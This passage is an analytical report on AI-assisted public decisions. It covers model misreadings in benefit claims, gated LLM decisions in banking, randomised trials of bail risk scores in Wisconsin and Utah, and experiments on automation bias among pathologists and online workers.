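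0.183 × 0.25 ≈ 0.046

or about 4.6 per cent. Out of 100,000 claims, that is roughly 4,600 wrong decisions by an engine that applied every rule correctly. For 99 per cent of files to be free of errors, the model would have to read each fact correctly about 99.9 per cent of the time.

The woman claiming help with her rent could easily be one of the 4,600. Suppose the income limit for her household is 1,900 a month, and her March payslip shows wages of 1,840, a travel refund of 100 and a total of 1,940. The scheme counts only wages, but the model records the total. The number is plausible and the quotation appears word for word on the payslip, so the record passes both checks. The engine then refuses the claim because 1,940 is over the limit. If her wages had been 1,200, the same mistake would have left her eligible, though perhaps for a little less money.

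The number of faulty files that change outcome therefore depends on how many people are close to a limit. An agency can estimate the model's influence directly by having officials read a random sample of files without seeing the model's output, running the engine again on the facts they record, and counting the outcomes that differ. The estimate is reliable only if the officials read carefully.

Independence is also an assumption. One blurred scan can cause errors in four facts at once, so the same number of errors affects fewer files. The central bank's results fit the assumption quite well, however. A security must meet six criteria, and for eligible securities the better of the two models, Command-R, recognised each criterion as met 89 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on the criterion. Multiplying the six rates gives about 80 per cent, close to the 82 per cent of eligible securities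 that the system accepted.

A security is rejected if it fails any one criterion, so a misreading is more likely to exclude an eligible security than to admit an ineligible one. Hamotskyi and colleagues consider this bias safe because staff can review doubtful documents and the bank avoids poor collateral. In a benefits system built the same way, the errors would mainly deny benefits to people who qualify, which is not safe for those who need the money for rent.

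Caseworkers also misread payslips, so 4.6 per cent is not obviously worse than what people do now. Blake reports in *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* that the payment error rate for US food benefits was 10.62 per cent in fiscal year 2025. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the payment error rate combines overpayments and underpayments rather than counting wrong decisions.

### Files that contradict themselves

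Some errors are in the file before any model reads it. An applicant may leave out her income, or the lease and the application form may give different household sizes. Sadowski and Chudziak (2026) tested models on files with such errors in *Solving versus Verifying*. From 91 SARA cases, they made 78 versions with a necessary number removed and 108 with an added sentence that contradicted a stated fact. The models in the study calculated the tax themselves, but a model that only fills in fields also has to choose between contradictory statements.

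When a number was missing, the models almost never gave the answer to the original case. But when the case contained a contradiction, the four most accurate models returned the original answer 63 to 76 per cent of the time without indicating a problem. In one case, Alice and her husband file separately and she owes $6,621. When a sentence was added saying that they file jointly, GPT-5 mini still answered $6,621.

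The same four models flagged 75 to 83 per cent of the conflicts when the researchers asked them, in a separate call, only whether the facts were complete and consistent. Repeating the calculation and looking for disagreement caught only 11 to 35 per cent. A separate check is therefore worthwhile for an agency, because refusing to answer whenever the check found a contradiction lowered accuracy on sound files by at most about 5 percentage points across all six models in the study.

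The check was useless for spotting missing facts, though. It labelled 80 per cent of the files that were in order as incomplete, usually because they didn't mention something a strict reader might want, such as the taxpayer's age. An agency that acted on that label would ask most applicants for documents it doesn't need. A fixed list of required fields is better for finding missing facts.

A model can also answer zero when a fact is missing. Qwen3.7-Plus answered $0 for 47 per cent of the files that lacked a necessary number. Zero is a valid amount of tax, so a later program would have no basis for flagging the answer.

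### When reading is already judging

Some facts are clerical, such as the start date of a lease. Two careful readers will write down the same date, and anyone can check it. Other facts are evaluative, such as whether two people "live together" as a couple or whether someone had "good cause" for leaving a job. Legislatures use such phrases so that a decision-maker can weigh the circumstances.

Suppose the rent scheme has a yes-or-no field for living with a partner, and the landlord's letter says that "she and Mark have always paid on time". If the model enters "yes", the engine adds Mark's wages to hers and refuses the claim. The model has then settled the only contested question in the case, although its task is nominally auxiliary. The record quotes the letter accurately and looks just like the record for a date.

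One Medicaid rule involves both kinds of fact. Medicaid is the US public health insurance for people on low incomes, and from January 2027 many adults will have to work or take part in other approved activities for 80 hours a month unless they are "medically frail". A program can add up the hours, but frailty is harder to establish, and 21 states had not yet defined it in March 2026, according to Cobb County Courier's *States Rush To Figure Out How To Enforce Trump’s Medicaid Work Requirements* (2026). Nebraska has since listed thousands of health conditions that could qualify. Such a list makes frailty a more clerical fact, because a model need only find a diagnosis in the record. The officials who write the list make the judgement instead, and someone with an unlisted illness needs another way to show that she is frail.

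Some evidence suggests that translating facts into formal records causes more errors when the facts are evaluative. On SARA questions that turn on a concept, such as who counts as a dependant, Kordjamshidi and colleagues' twelve models averaged 89 per cent on their own and 79 per cent with the solver. The Prolog facts may leave out details that matter to the concept. The researchers instead point to the simpler reasoning these questions require, and memorised answers may have helped the models working alone. Sadowski and Chudziak had a similar difficulty with their checking step, which caught 95 to 97 per cent of conflicts about filing status but only 30 to 59 per cent of those about dependants. "Has a child" and "has no dependants" can both be true, because whether a child is legally a dependant also depends on the child's age, residence and support.

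*DeonticBench* (2026), a benchmark on legal rules, instructed a model to extract the facts of US immigration appeals and leave out any application of the law. That instruction works for a field such as the date of entry, but it can't work for a field whose name is already a legal conclusion.

It is better to have the model report the separate facts behind the conclusion, such as whether two documents give the same address, whether there is a joint bank account and who pays the electricity bill, with a quotation for each. An official then decides whether the two people live together and enters that conclusion under their own name. This saves less time, but only on claims where it is unclear whether they live together. The distinction between reporting facts and drawing the conclusion is also relevant to how European law treats extraction tools.

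### Gates around a model that still decides

Some designers put fixed rules around a model instead of after it. *Mechanical Enforcement for LLM Governance* (de la Chica Rodríguez and Martí-González, 2026) reports a test of this approach at a research lab of the bank Santander. Llama 3.1 70B decided 300 invented banking cases, and could approve, approve with conditions, escalate, defer or decline each one.

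One version of the system simply put the bank's policy in the prompt. Another added *hard gates*, fixed conditions that settle a case whatever the model would have said. Most of them apply before the model sees the case:

| Condition | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Sanctions flag and risk score above 0.9 | Decline |
| Money-laundering flag and risk score above 0.7 | Decline |
| Insider flag | Escalate |
| Amount above $1 million and risk score above 0.7 | Escalate |
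| Less than 15 per cent of the information present | Defer |

One gate acts after the model decides: if less than 30 per cent of the information is present, the program replaces the model's decision with a deferral, or with an escalation if the risk score is also above 0.7. In this version, a program also draws up the options and checks the length and vocabulary of the model's reasons.

Accuracy rose from 42 to 91 per cent, and the Matthews correlation coefficient, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, rose from 0.43 to 0.88. The researchers credit the gates with taking clear-cut cases away from the model, but that can explain only part of the gain. The gates settled 32.7 per cent of cases, so even if the model had previously got all of those wrong, settling them correctly would have raised accuracy only to about 75 per cent. The rest of the gain must have come from cases the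 model still decided, presumably because of the other controls. The test also favoured fixed rules, because its "correct" answers came from a rule-based score that partly used the same risk scores as the gates.

In the remaining two-thirds of cases, the model made the final decision. When the researchers reversed the order of the fields and softened the language about risk, 26 per cent of all decisions changed, compared with 33 per cent without the gates. About 41 per cent of the model's own deferrals still contained nothing specific or useful. The share for all deferrals fell from 27 to 7 per cent because the gates' deferrals use fixed templates, which score perfectly by design.

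The gates are useful limits, since nobody with a sanctions flag and a risk score of 0.95 gets approved, however the application is worded. But they don't separate the model from the decision, because without the model, two-thirds of the cases in the gated system would have no decision. In the rent scheme, if the language model broke down, a clerk could type in the facts and the engine would still produce a result.

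### Finding the misreading on appeal

The woman with the travel refund can win her appeal only if someone traces the figure of 1,940 back to the payslip. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, offer a framework for deciding what an organisation must record to make such tracing possible. They base it on English administrative law, under which courts generally examine how an official reached a decision rather than whether it was right. An official may not rely on factually inaccurate information, so relying on a misread wage is a flaw in the process.

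Their framework runs from commissioning a system, through building the model and making decisions, to later investigation. For the decision stage, they recommend keeping the model's inputs and outputs, the versions in use, and what the people involved saw and did. Applied to the rent claim, that means roughly the following:

| The log holds | Her adviser can find out |
|---|---|
| The uploaded payslip and the text the software made from it | Whether the conversion lost or scrambled a line |
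| The model's version, instructions and original output | Whether the model or a later program produced the 1,940 |
| The quotation and its position on the page | That the figure came from the line for the total |
| The result of each validation check | Whether a check failed and someone overrode it |
| What the person confirming saw and changed, and when | Whether anyone had a chance to notice the refund |
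| The facts and the version of the rules that the engine used | That the limit was 1,900 on that day |

*Confidently Wrong* describes a trace from the result back to the legislation for the Aethis system. That trace alone would only make this refusal look sound, because 1,940 is above the limit. The agency also needs a trace from the fact back to the document.

Cobbe and colleagues insist that the log record what happened, since daily practice tends to drift from the official procedure. If the manual requires an official to compare every field with its source, but the log shows 40 fields confirmed in 20 seconds, the tribunal should rely on the log. They also warn against recording everything, because payslips and medical letters are sensitive and the relevant line can be hard to find in a huge file.

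The refusal letter should give the fact and its source, such as "wages of 1,940, from your March payslip". The applicant can then spot a wrong figure without knowing that a model was involved. If the letter says only that her income is too high, she may never ask for the log.

Individual logs don't show how often the system misreads records, or for whom. To measure that, the agency has to keep its test results, broken down by field, document type and language. In Michigan, the ACLU, a civil-liberties group, had to request records to find out what evidence the state had that an AI tool for reviewing food-benefit cases worked. The group also wanted to know whether the tool made mistakes on applications from people writing in a second language, according to Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* (2026).

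A good log also helps people who never appeal. Once the agency knows the model took the wrong line from one payslip, it can search for every claim whose wage quotation begins with "Total", correct the figures and rerun the engine.

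## Risk scores shown to judges in bail hearings

An agency can correct a fact and rerun a rule engine to see whether the result changes, but it can't do the same with a judge's decision, so finding out how much a model influences judges takes an experiment. In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) describe what they believe was the first randomised trial of a risk score with real judicial decisions, conducted at bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin.

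At a bail hearing, usually held soon after an arrest, a judge decides the terms on which the person can go home until the case ends. The person has not been convicted, so courts are supposed to avoid jail unless the risk of release is high enough. In Dane County, the main choice is between a signature bond, which is a promise to return to court, and cash bail, which the person must deposit before leaving. This choice does not fully determine who is released, because some people pay the bail and some with a signature bond stay in jail for other reasons, such as a request from immigration authorities to hold them.

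### Nine facts, three scores and a fixed formula

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) estimates three risks: that the person will miss a court hearing, be arrested for a new crime, or be arrested for a new violent crime. It is a simple statistical score and involves no language model. According to *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, 2020), the foundation Arnold Ventures paid for the PSA's development, which ended in 2013. The developers reviewed past data on criminal histories, new crimes and missed hearings to find which facts predicted a new crime or a missed hearing. They wanted a tool that would work anywhere in the United States and not require an interview with the arrested person.

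The result is a points system with public weights, which Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2021) reproduce in *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation*:

| Fact | Missed hearing | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current charge is violent | – | – | 2 (3 if aged 20 or under) |
| Another charge was pending | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Earlier conviction | 1 | 1 (2 if both misdemeanour and felony) | 1 |
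| Earlier violent conviction | – | 1 (2 if three or more) | 1 (2 if three or more) |
| Earlier sentence to incarceration | – | 2 | – |
| Missed hearing in the past two years | 2 (4 if two or more) | 1 (2 if two or more) | – |
| Missed hearing before that | 1 | – | – |
| Aged 22 or under | – | 2 | – |

There are nine inputs because misdemeanour and felony convictions count separately. Race and sex are not inputs. The points in the first two columns convert to scores from 1 to 6, and four or more points in the last column trigger a warning flag for violence.

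A separate formula, the Decision Making Framework, turns the scores into a recommendation. The scores work the same way everywhere, but each jurisdiction sets its own formula to suit its laws, policies and resources. In Dane County during the trial, the formula recommended cash bail for anyone who had the violence flag, was charged with certain serious violent offences or had been extradited. For everyone else, it recommended cash bail if either of the other scores was 5 or 6, and a signature bond if both were lower.

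For example, a 30-year-old arrested for shoplifting who has another charge pending, one misdemeanour conviction and one missed hearing last year would get 4 points for missed hearings and 5 for new arrests. Both convert to a score of 4, so the formula would recommend a signature bond. If he had missed a second hearing last year, he would have 6 points for each. His missed-hearing score would rise to 5, and the formula would recommend cash bail.

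The learned model produces only the scores, and people wrote the formula. In the earlier examples, a fixed program of this kind decided the case, but here its output is advice that the judge may ignore. A defence lawyer can at least check the inputs against the client's record and redo the sums.

### Withholding the printout at random

Urban Milwaukee's *Algorithms Can Decide Pre-Trial Jail* describes a Dane County hearing for a man who had three pending misdemeanour cases and had missed a court date. The prosecution asked for $300 in cash bail, and the public defender asked for a signature bond. The official in charge called it "a close call" and then said, "I'll order a signature bond and go along with the Public Safety Assessment." No record of the hearing can show whether the recommendation changed the decision or the official would have ordered a signature bond anyway.

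A trial across many hearings can show how often the recommendation makes a difference. Staff calculate the recommendation for every case but show it to the judge only in cases chosen at random. The two groups should then contain the same mix of people. If decisions match the recommendation more often when the judge sees it, by more than chance would explain, then showing it caused the difference.

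In Dane County a clerk numbered cases in the order they arrived, and prosecutors could not influence the numbers. The judge received a printout with the scores, the recommendation and the criminal history they were based on only if the case number's last digit was even. In every case the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and sometimes heard from the lawyers about the arrested person's job, family, local ties or record.

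The trial ran from the middle of 2017 to the end of 2019. The most detailed published analyses cover its first year, with 1,891 people who each count once, at their first arrest in the study. One judge decided all these cases. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, compared the decisions with the recommendations:

| Recommendation and decision | Printout withheld | Printout shown |
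|---|---|---|
| Both signature bond | 510 | 543 |
| Both cash bail | 149 | 173 |
| Cash bail recommended, signature bond given | 195 | 162 |
| Signature bond recommended, cash bail given | 89 | 70 |
| Agreement rate | 69.9% | 75.5% |

Agreement rose by about 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0, 95 per cent interval roughly 1.7 to 9.5). The agreement rate of 75.5 per cent would have been misleading on its own, as would a count of overrides, which job centres sometimes keep.

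By Wang and Baiocchi's arithmetic, the printout changed at least 5.6 per cent of decisions.

### Cash bail, arrests and missed hearings

The share of people given cash bail barely changed. The counts that Imai and colleagues published yield the following differences, in percentage points, with 95 per cent intervals:

| | Printout withheld | Printout shown | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash bail, everyone | 25.2% | 25.6% | +0.4 (−3.5 to 4.3) |
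| Cash bail, women | 20.9% | 16.2% | −4.7 (−12.4 to 2.9) |
| Cash bail, men | 26.4% | 28.2% | +1.9 (−2.7 to 6.4) |
| Cash bail, non-white men | 28.7% | 29.9% | +1.2 (−5.4 to 7.8) |
| Cash bail, white men | 24.1% | 26.6% | +2.4 (−3.7 to 8.6) |
| Missed a hearing | 29.3% | 29.7% | +0.5 (−3.6 to 4.6) |
| New arrest | 28.0% | 27.3% | −0.7 (−4.7 to 3.4) |
| New violent arrest | 5.2% | 6.3% | +1.1 (−1.0 to 3.2) |

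Every interval includes zero. The figures for missed hearings are the least certain, because an updated version of the data puts the overall rate at 18 per cent, not 29.

The printout could influence the judge's decisions without changing the total. When the formula recommended cash bail, the judge imposed it on 43.3 per cent of people without the printout and 51.6 per cent with it, a rise of 8.3 points (0.8 to 15.8). When the formula recommended a signature bond, the share given cash bail fell from 14.9 to 11.4 per cent, a drop of 3.4 points (from a drop of 7.2 to a rise of 0.4). The formula recommended signature bonds far more often than cash bail, so the smaller shift affected more people and the two shifts nearly cancelled out.

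Imai and colleagues also used a statistical model to estimate effects for people at different levels of risk. The printout appeared to make the judge more lenient towards women at every level of risk, and stricter towards men where there was a risk of violent crime. The gap between the sexes therefore seemed to widen, even though sex is not an input to the risk scores. They found no significant change in the gap between white and non-white men. They could not estimate effects for white and non-white women separately, because the first year included only 400 women. These findings are tentative, and the simple comparison in the table cannot confirm the difference between the sexes.

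*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports the final results, which cover all 30 months of cases with two years of follow-up. Judges' decisions again shifted modestly towards the recommendations. Among people whose score for new arrests was 5, for example, 58 per cent received a signature bond without the printout and 45 per cent with it. Most of the difference was made up by cash bail of $500 or less. But new arrests, missed hearings, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not change significantly. New arrests, for instance, occurred in 27 per cent of cases without the printout and 28 per cent with it.

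Danser and colleagues offer two explanations, which they call their best guesses. The first is that the scores did not sort people well in Dane County, where people with different scores missed hearings at surprisingly similar rates. The second is that bail seemed to have little effect on behaviour. They estimate that only about 5 per cent of arrested people would misbehave with a signature bond but not with cash bail.

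If that estimate is right, even a good score could have achieved little. Suppose the printout changed 5.6 per cent of decisions, and one in twenty of those concerned a person whose behaviour depended on bail. The change would then affect

0.056 × 0.05 = 0.0028

or about 3 people in every 1,000. The first-year trial could not have detected such a small effect, since its interval for new arrests extended about 4 points either way.

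The county acted before these results were available. In a 2019 memo, *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, Clark-Bernhardt, a county manager, announced that staff would print the assessment for all eligible people in custody from 3 January 2020. The final report came out four years later.

### Outcomes that nobody observes

The trial can also test whether the printout made decisions more accurate, but this is harder because outcomes under a signature bond are known only for people who received one. When someone given cash bail stays in jail, nobody knows whether they would have committed a crime if released. Anyone who fits a risk score to past cases has the same problem.

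Ben-Michael and colleagues treat each decision as a prediction about what the person would do if released on a signature bond. A signature bond counts as an error if the person then offends or misses a hearing. Cash bail counts as an error if the person would have done neither on a signature bond. Researchers can directly count only the first kind of error.

Random assignment makes it possible to compare the second kind as well. The share of people who would stay out of trouble with a signature bond should be the same in both groups, apart from chance. Each of these people received either a signature bond or unnecessary cash bail, so

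would stay out of trouble = signature bond and no trouble + unnecessary cash bail

If the printout raises the first share on the right, it must lower the second by the same amount, even though nobody knows how large the second share is.

In the first-year counts for new arrests, the share of cases in which someone received a signature bond and was not arrested again was 52.39 per cent without the printout and 53.06 per cent with it. Unnecessary cash bail therefore fell by 0.67 percentage points. Signature bonds followed by a new arrest fell from 22.38 to 21.31 per cent, or by 1.07 points. Together, the two kinds of error fell by 1.74 points, but the 95 per cent interval runs from a fall of 9.0 to a rise of 5.5. With the updated data, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant improvement for any of the three outcomes.

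They also compared the judge with the formula acting alone, although the trial never let the formula decide a case. Where the judge gave a signature bond, the outcome is known whatever the formula recommended. Where both chose cash bail, they were either both right or both wrong, so these cases don't affect the comparison. The uncertainty comes from cases in which the judge imposed cash bail but the formula recommended a signature bond, such as the 89 in the group without printouts. Assuming first that all 89 would have got into trouble with a signature bond, and then that none would, sets limits on how much better or worse than the judge the formula could be.

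Even at the most favourable limit, following the formula would have led to substantially more unnecessary cash bail than the judge's decisions did. For violent crime, it would also have led to more errors overall. This is unsurprising because, in the group without printouts, the formula recommended cash bail for 344 people and the judge imposed it on 238, while only about one person in twenty was later arrested for violence. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that replacing the judge with a large language model would also have produced worse decisions.

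These comparisons of total errors count unnecessary cash bail and a missed crime as equally bad. Someone who considers a violent crime far worse than an unnecessary $500 deposit could rank the judge and the formula differently.

### Utah, where judges read paper files

A second trial tested the same scores under different conditions. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 9,855 people, again counted at their first arrest, in Davis, Morgan, Utah and Weber counties in Utah. Judges there made the first release decision without a hearing, and no lawyer spoke for either side. The judges read the charges and a police officer's short sworn statement online, and could also look up the person's criminal history.

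The trial randomly assigned each defendant, rather than each case, to a group. A person arrested three times during the study therefore stayed in the same group, and the judge saw the assessment either every time or never. The trial excluded people with out-of-state records that Utah's software could not read.

Utah's judges made much harsher decisions than the formula recommended. In 52.7 per cent of all cases decided without the assessment, they required cash bail although the formula recommended release without it. The figure was 46.1 per cent when judges saw the assessment.

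| Share of all cases | Assessment withheld | Assessment shown |
|---|---|---|
| Released without cash bail, as recommended | 13.3% | 18.0% |
| Released without cash bail, against the recommendation | 5.0% | 5.6% |
| All released without cash bail | 18.3% | 23.6% |

In Utah, release without cash bail rose by 5.3 percentage points (95 per cent interval roughly 3.7 to 6.9). Agreement with the recommendation rose from about 42 to 48 per cent, almost the same shift as in Dane County. But the changes in judges' decisions cancelled out in Dane County, while most of those in Utah were towards release. The effect of showing a score therefore depends on how judges were deciding before and on the local formula. Even when they had the assessment, Utah's judges required cash bail from about seven in ten of the people with a recommendation for release without it.

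The scores also seem to have been more informative in Utah. Among people whom judges released without seeing the assessment, 9.8 per cent of those with a recommendation for release were rearrested within two years, compared with 17.4 per cent of the others.

The paper's main argument is that risk alone cannot identify who should get cash bail. Suppose two people each have a 30 per cent chance of a new arrest if released without it. Bail would reduce the first person's chance to 5 per cent and leave the second's at 30. They have the same risk score, but bail is useful only for the first. Imai and colleagues sort people into four types:

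| Type | New arrest if released without bail | New arrest with cash bail |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | no | no |
| Preventable | yes | no |
| Hopeless | yes | yes |
| Backlash | no | yes |

Showing judges the assessment in Utah led to more releases without bail. Such releases help people in the safe and backlash groups but do harm when the person is in the preventable group, because bail would have stopped a crime. In hopeless cases, the main benefit is avoiding the cost of bail that would not have prevented a crime. Whether the assessment improves decisions overall depends on how many people of each type it affects and how much weight each result deserves.

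Imai and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with many different weights. The larger the penalty they set for cash bail itself, the more often decisions made with the assessment came out better. Adding a penalty for unnecessary bail also favoured the assessment at first, but the advantage weakened as that penalty grew, because their formula raised the penalty for failing to impose useful bail too. For some weights, they could not tell from the data whether decisions were better with or without the assessment.

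Nobody can observe one person's outcome both with and without bail, so the researchers can only estimate the share of people in each type. They cannot identify the individuals for whom the assessment is worth reading. The comparison of judges with and without the assessment depends on random assignment, as in Dane County. The search for the best possible bail rule also assumes that the researchers had all the information the judges used, so they obtained the officers' statements and used a language model to turn the text into data.

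### What a judge learns from the printout

Both trials assume that seeing the score in one case does not affect a judge's decision in the next. But a judge who has read a few hundred printouts may learn that two recent missed hearings usually lead to a recommendation of cash bail. She can then apply that rule without a printout if a lawyer mentions the missed hearings. Decisions made without the printout would then resemble those made with it, and the trials would underestimate the tool's influence.

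Dane County's judge had about a month for this kind of learning before the trial started, because the county began handing out the printouts in late spring 2017, according to Greiner and colleagues. The prosecution and the defence also received the printouts in the trial, so the measured effect includes any change in what the lawyers argued.

The design of a trial can distort its result in other ways, as *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* shows with a simple model. In one version, a judge pays more attention to the recommendations the more often she sees them. When she disagrees with a recommendation, she follows it with probability

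b + a × (share of cases with a printout)

where b is her willingness to follow a recommendation she rarely sees and a is the effect of seeing more of them. Suppose b is 0.15 and a is 0.2, and that following every recommendation would raise the share of people given cash bail by 10 points. With printouts in half the cases, she follows 25 per cent of the recommendations she disagrees with, and the trial measures an effect of 2.5 points. If the county then uses printouts in every case, she follows 35 per cent, and the effect is 3.5 points.

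A trial with printouts in half the cases can also overestimate their effect. This happens if frequent warnings of high risk wear a judge out, so that she follows fewer of them once every case has a printout. Simulations based on the Dane County data compared giving each simulated judge printouts in half the cases with giving one judge all the printouts and another none. The estimated effect changed up to tenfold for non-white women and very little for white men. The researchers assumed how the simulated judges would behave, so the simulations show only how large the distortion could be.

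Imai and colleagues tested the Dane County data for effects of one case on another and found none that were significant. But their test shuffled the order of the cases and kept the overall share of printouts at one half, so it could not detect a change in behaviour that came from that share. A better design would randomly assign some judges to see the score in every case and others never to see it. That takes many judges, and the first-year data from Dane County come from only one.

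### State v. Loomis

The leading American case on how much influence a score may lawfully have also comes from Wisconsin, though it concerned sentencing rather than bail. Eric Loomis challenged his prison sentence because the judge had considered a score from COMPAS, a commercial risk tool whose maker kept its weights secret. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It held that a judge may consider such a score but may not use it to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. The judge must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence, and reports containing the score must warn of its limitations.

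The sentencing judge had said that Loomis would have received the same sentence without the score. An appeal court cannot check that claim, although it can check whether the stated reasons support the sentence. A randomised trial can test the effect of hiding the score, but only across many cases.

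## Experiments on people who check a model's suggestion

Experiments in courtrooms can show that a score changed decisions, but seldom whether it improved them. In a laboratory, researchers can use cases with known answers and make some suggestions wrong on purpose. They can then count how often people follow bad advice and test ways to make this less common.

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In a *commission error*, a person acts on a wrong output, as when an official confirms 1,940 as a claimant's monthly wages because the model entered that figure. In an *omission error*, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it, as when the official never opens an expired lease because no warning appeared beside it. The experiments below mostly concern commission errors.

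*Anchoring* is people's tendency to shift their estimates toward a figure they saw early on. Someone can reject the model's estimate and still give an answer closer to it than they would have given alone, so even a rejected suggestion can change a decision.

### Tumour cells and the 25 per cent line

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) tested both effects on 28 people who work in pathology, 25 of them pathologists. The participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in images of stained tissue. This figure matters because a genetic test can miss a mutation if the sample contains too few tumour cells.

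Each participant first estimated 20 images alone. Two weeks later, they estimated the same images again while seeing predictions from a working image-recognition model. The model was very accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest. In each round, half the images came with a ten-second countdown.

With the model's help, the experts' mean error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. One common form of DNA sequencing needs at least 25 per cent tumour cells, so the researchers also checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of that threshold. In 67 of the 560 assisted estimates, an expert who had first disagreed with the model about the threshold switched to the model's side. Of these switches, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. Mean error could still fall because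 an estimate can improve without crossing the threshold, as when an expert moves from 70 to 55 per cent and the truth is 50.

Rosbach and colleagues report an automation bias rate of about 7 per cent, which is 38 harmful changes divided by all 560 assisted estimates. That total includes estimates where the model was right or the expert had been wrong from the start, and neither could count as a harmful change. The rate is therefore not the chance that an expert gives in to a bad suggestion. If a correct expert had faced a wrong model 140 times, for example, that chance would be 38 in 140, or 27 per cent.

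The model may not have caused all 38 changes. An expert who looks at the same image twice may estimate 27 per cent the first time and 23 per cent the second. No group made both estimates without the model, so the experiment did not measure how often this happens. The rate also leaves out large errors that leave the estimate on the same side of the cutoff.

Other figures that look similar measure different things. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, cites a laboratory study in which people changed 7 per cent of their predictions after seeing an algorithm's advice. That figure includes changes for the better, so the nearest equivalent in the pathology experiment is 67 in 560, or 12 per cent. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a much larger effect among 27 radiologists who rated mammograms. The least experienced radiologists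 were right 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the rates were 82 and 46 per cent. The lower rates cover only cases where the suggestion was wrong, and the drop combines the harm of bad advice with the loss of good advice.

### How much weight the model's figure gets

Rosbach and colleagues also estimated how far the model pulled the experts' answers, using a weighted average:

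final estimate = (1 − w) × own first estimate + w × model's estimate

The weight w came out at about 0.44. An expert who first said 20 per cent and then saw a prediction of 40 would therefore end up, on average, at roughly

0.56 × 20 + 0.44 × 40 = 28.8

which is over the 25 per cent line, although she moved less than halfway towards the model.

A weight near one half is sensible when the two estimates are independent and equally good. But the experts also moved towards the model's estimate when it was further from the truth than their own. They moved less in those cases, so they could partly tell good advice from bad.

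The countdown raised the weight from 0.41 to 0.48. Harmful crossings were equally common with and without it, at 19 in 280, but the average error in those cases rose from 19 to 28 percentage points. With so few cases, that increase is only weak evidence of an effect. Experts with more years in the field relied on the model less.

### Checking figures from company reports

A much larger experiment used an office task like checking a payslip. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 online workers compare greenhouse gas figures with tables from company reports. Each worker saw ten tables, each with a figure "according to the AI", and marked the figure correct or incorrect. The researchers had written these suggestions themselves. They scored only the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure.

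Three conditions varied at random:

| Condition | Result on the last seven tables |
|---|---|
| Workers who rejected a figure had to type the right one, or did not | Fewer rejections with the requirement; accuracy 68% with it and 66% without |
| The first three suggestions were all right, or all wrong | No clear effect |
| The most accurate tenth earned a bonus of £0.75, or nobody did | No clear effect |

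The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites this experiment as evidence of automation bias, because workers corrected fewer wrong suggestions when correcting them took extra typing. But workers also rejected fewer right suggestions, so their overall accuracy did not fall. It was slightly higher in the raw figures and unchanged once the researchers adjusted for differences between workers.

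Workers who liked AI also missed more errors. Beck and colleagues had measured this attitude a week earlier, in a survey that 1,230 of the workers took. They could not assign attitudes at random, so some other difference between the workers may explain the result.

Workers caught 82 per cent of misspelled figures and about 77 per cent of figures from the wrong row or year, but only 31 per cent of errors that required them to understand the rules for what counts as a valid figure. The travel refund in the rent claim is partly this last kind of error, since an official will object to the 1,940 only if she remembers that the scheme counts wages alone.

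### Judging before seeing the suggestion

One remedy is to have the official record her own decision before the system shows her the model's suggestion. *Bias by Necessity* (2026) gives some support to this order, though the numbers it showed participants were not advice from a model. Participants made an estimate from background information and saw a number either before or after reading that information. If the true value was 100 and the number was 40, the results correspond to average estimates of about 71 when participants saw the number before the information and 81 when they saw it afterwards. The paper's standardised effect size is smaller than its averages imply, so the strength of the effect is uncertain.

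*To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested three *cognitive forcing* designs, which make people think before they can accept an AI's suggestion, with 199 participants. People using these designs followed wrong advice less often than people who saw the suggestion with a simple explanation. They also followed correct advice less often, as *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) notes. In a later experiment cited by *AI Watchdog* (2026), three forcing designs did not reduce bias among 373 participants judging the risk of violence in psychiatry. In both experiments, the designs worked worst for people who don't enjoy effortful thinking, who may need them most.

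People can also anchor on their own first judgement. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) describes an earlier study in which people who had already decided were less likely to change their minds when they had little time.

If officials record a decision both before and after seeing the model's suggestion, an agency can also count the changed decisions across all claims. This count is an imperfect measure of the model's influence, because an official who knows a suggestion is coming may not put much effort into her first answer.

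### Showing evidence without a recommendation

The system could also show only the evidence, without a recommendation. An official deciding whether a claimant lives with a partner would see the addresses and bank records, but not the label "likely couple". *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) argues that most decision support does too little to help people compare the options, because it explains only the machine's own choice, even when it withholds that choice at first.

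*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* tested this remedy with 35 clinicians who treat severe injuries. They heard 12 simulated cases and decided under time pressure whether each child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. In some cases they had no support. In others a display summarised the findings, and in the rest the display also gave a recommendation at the end. A quarter of the recommendations were wrong.

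| Comparison | Odds ratio for a correct decision | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Summary v no support | 1.26 | 0.79 to 1.98 |
| Summary and recommendation v no support | 1.80 | 1.21 to 2.70 |
| Summary and recommendation v summary | 1.44 | 0.96 to 2.14 |

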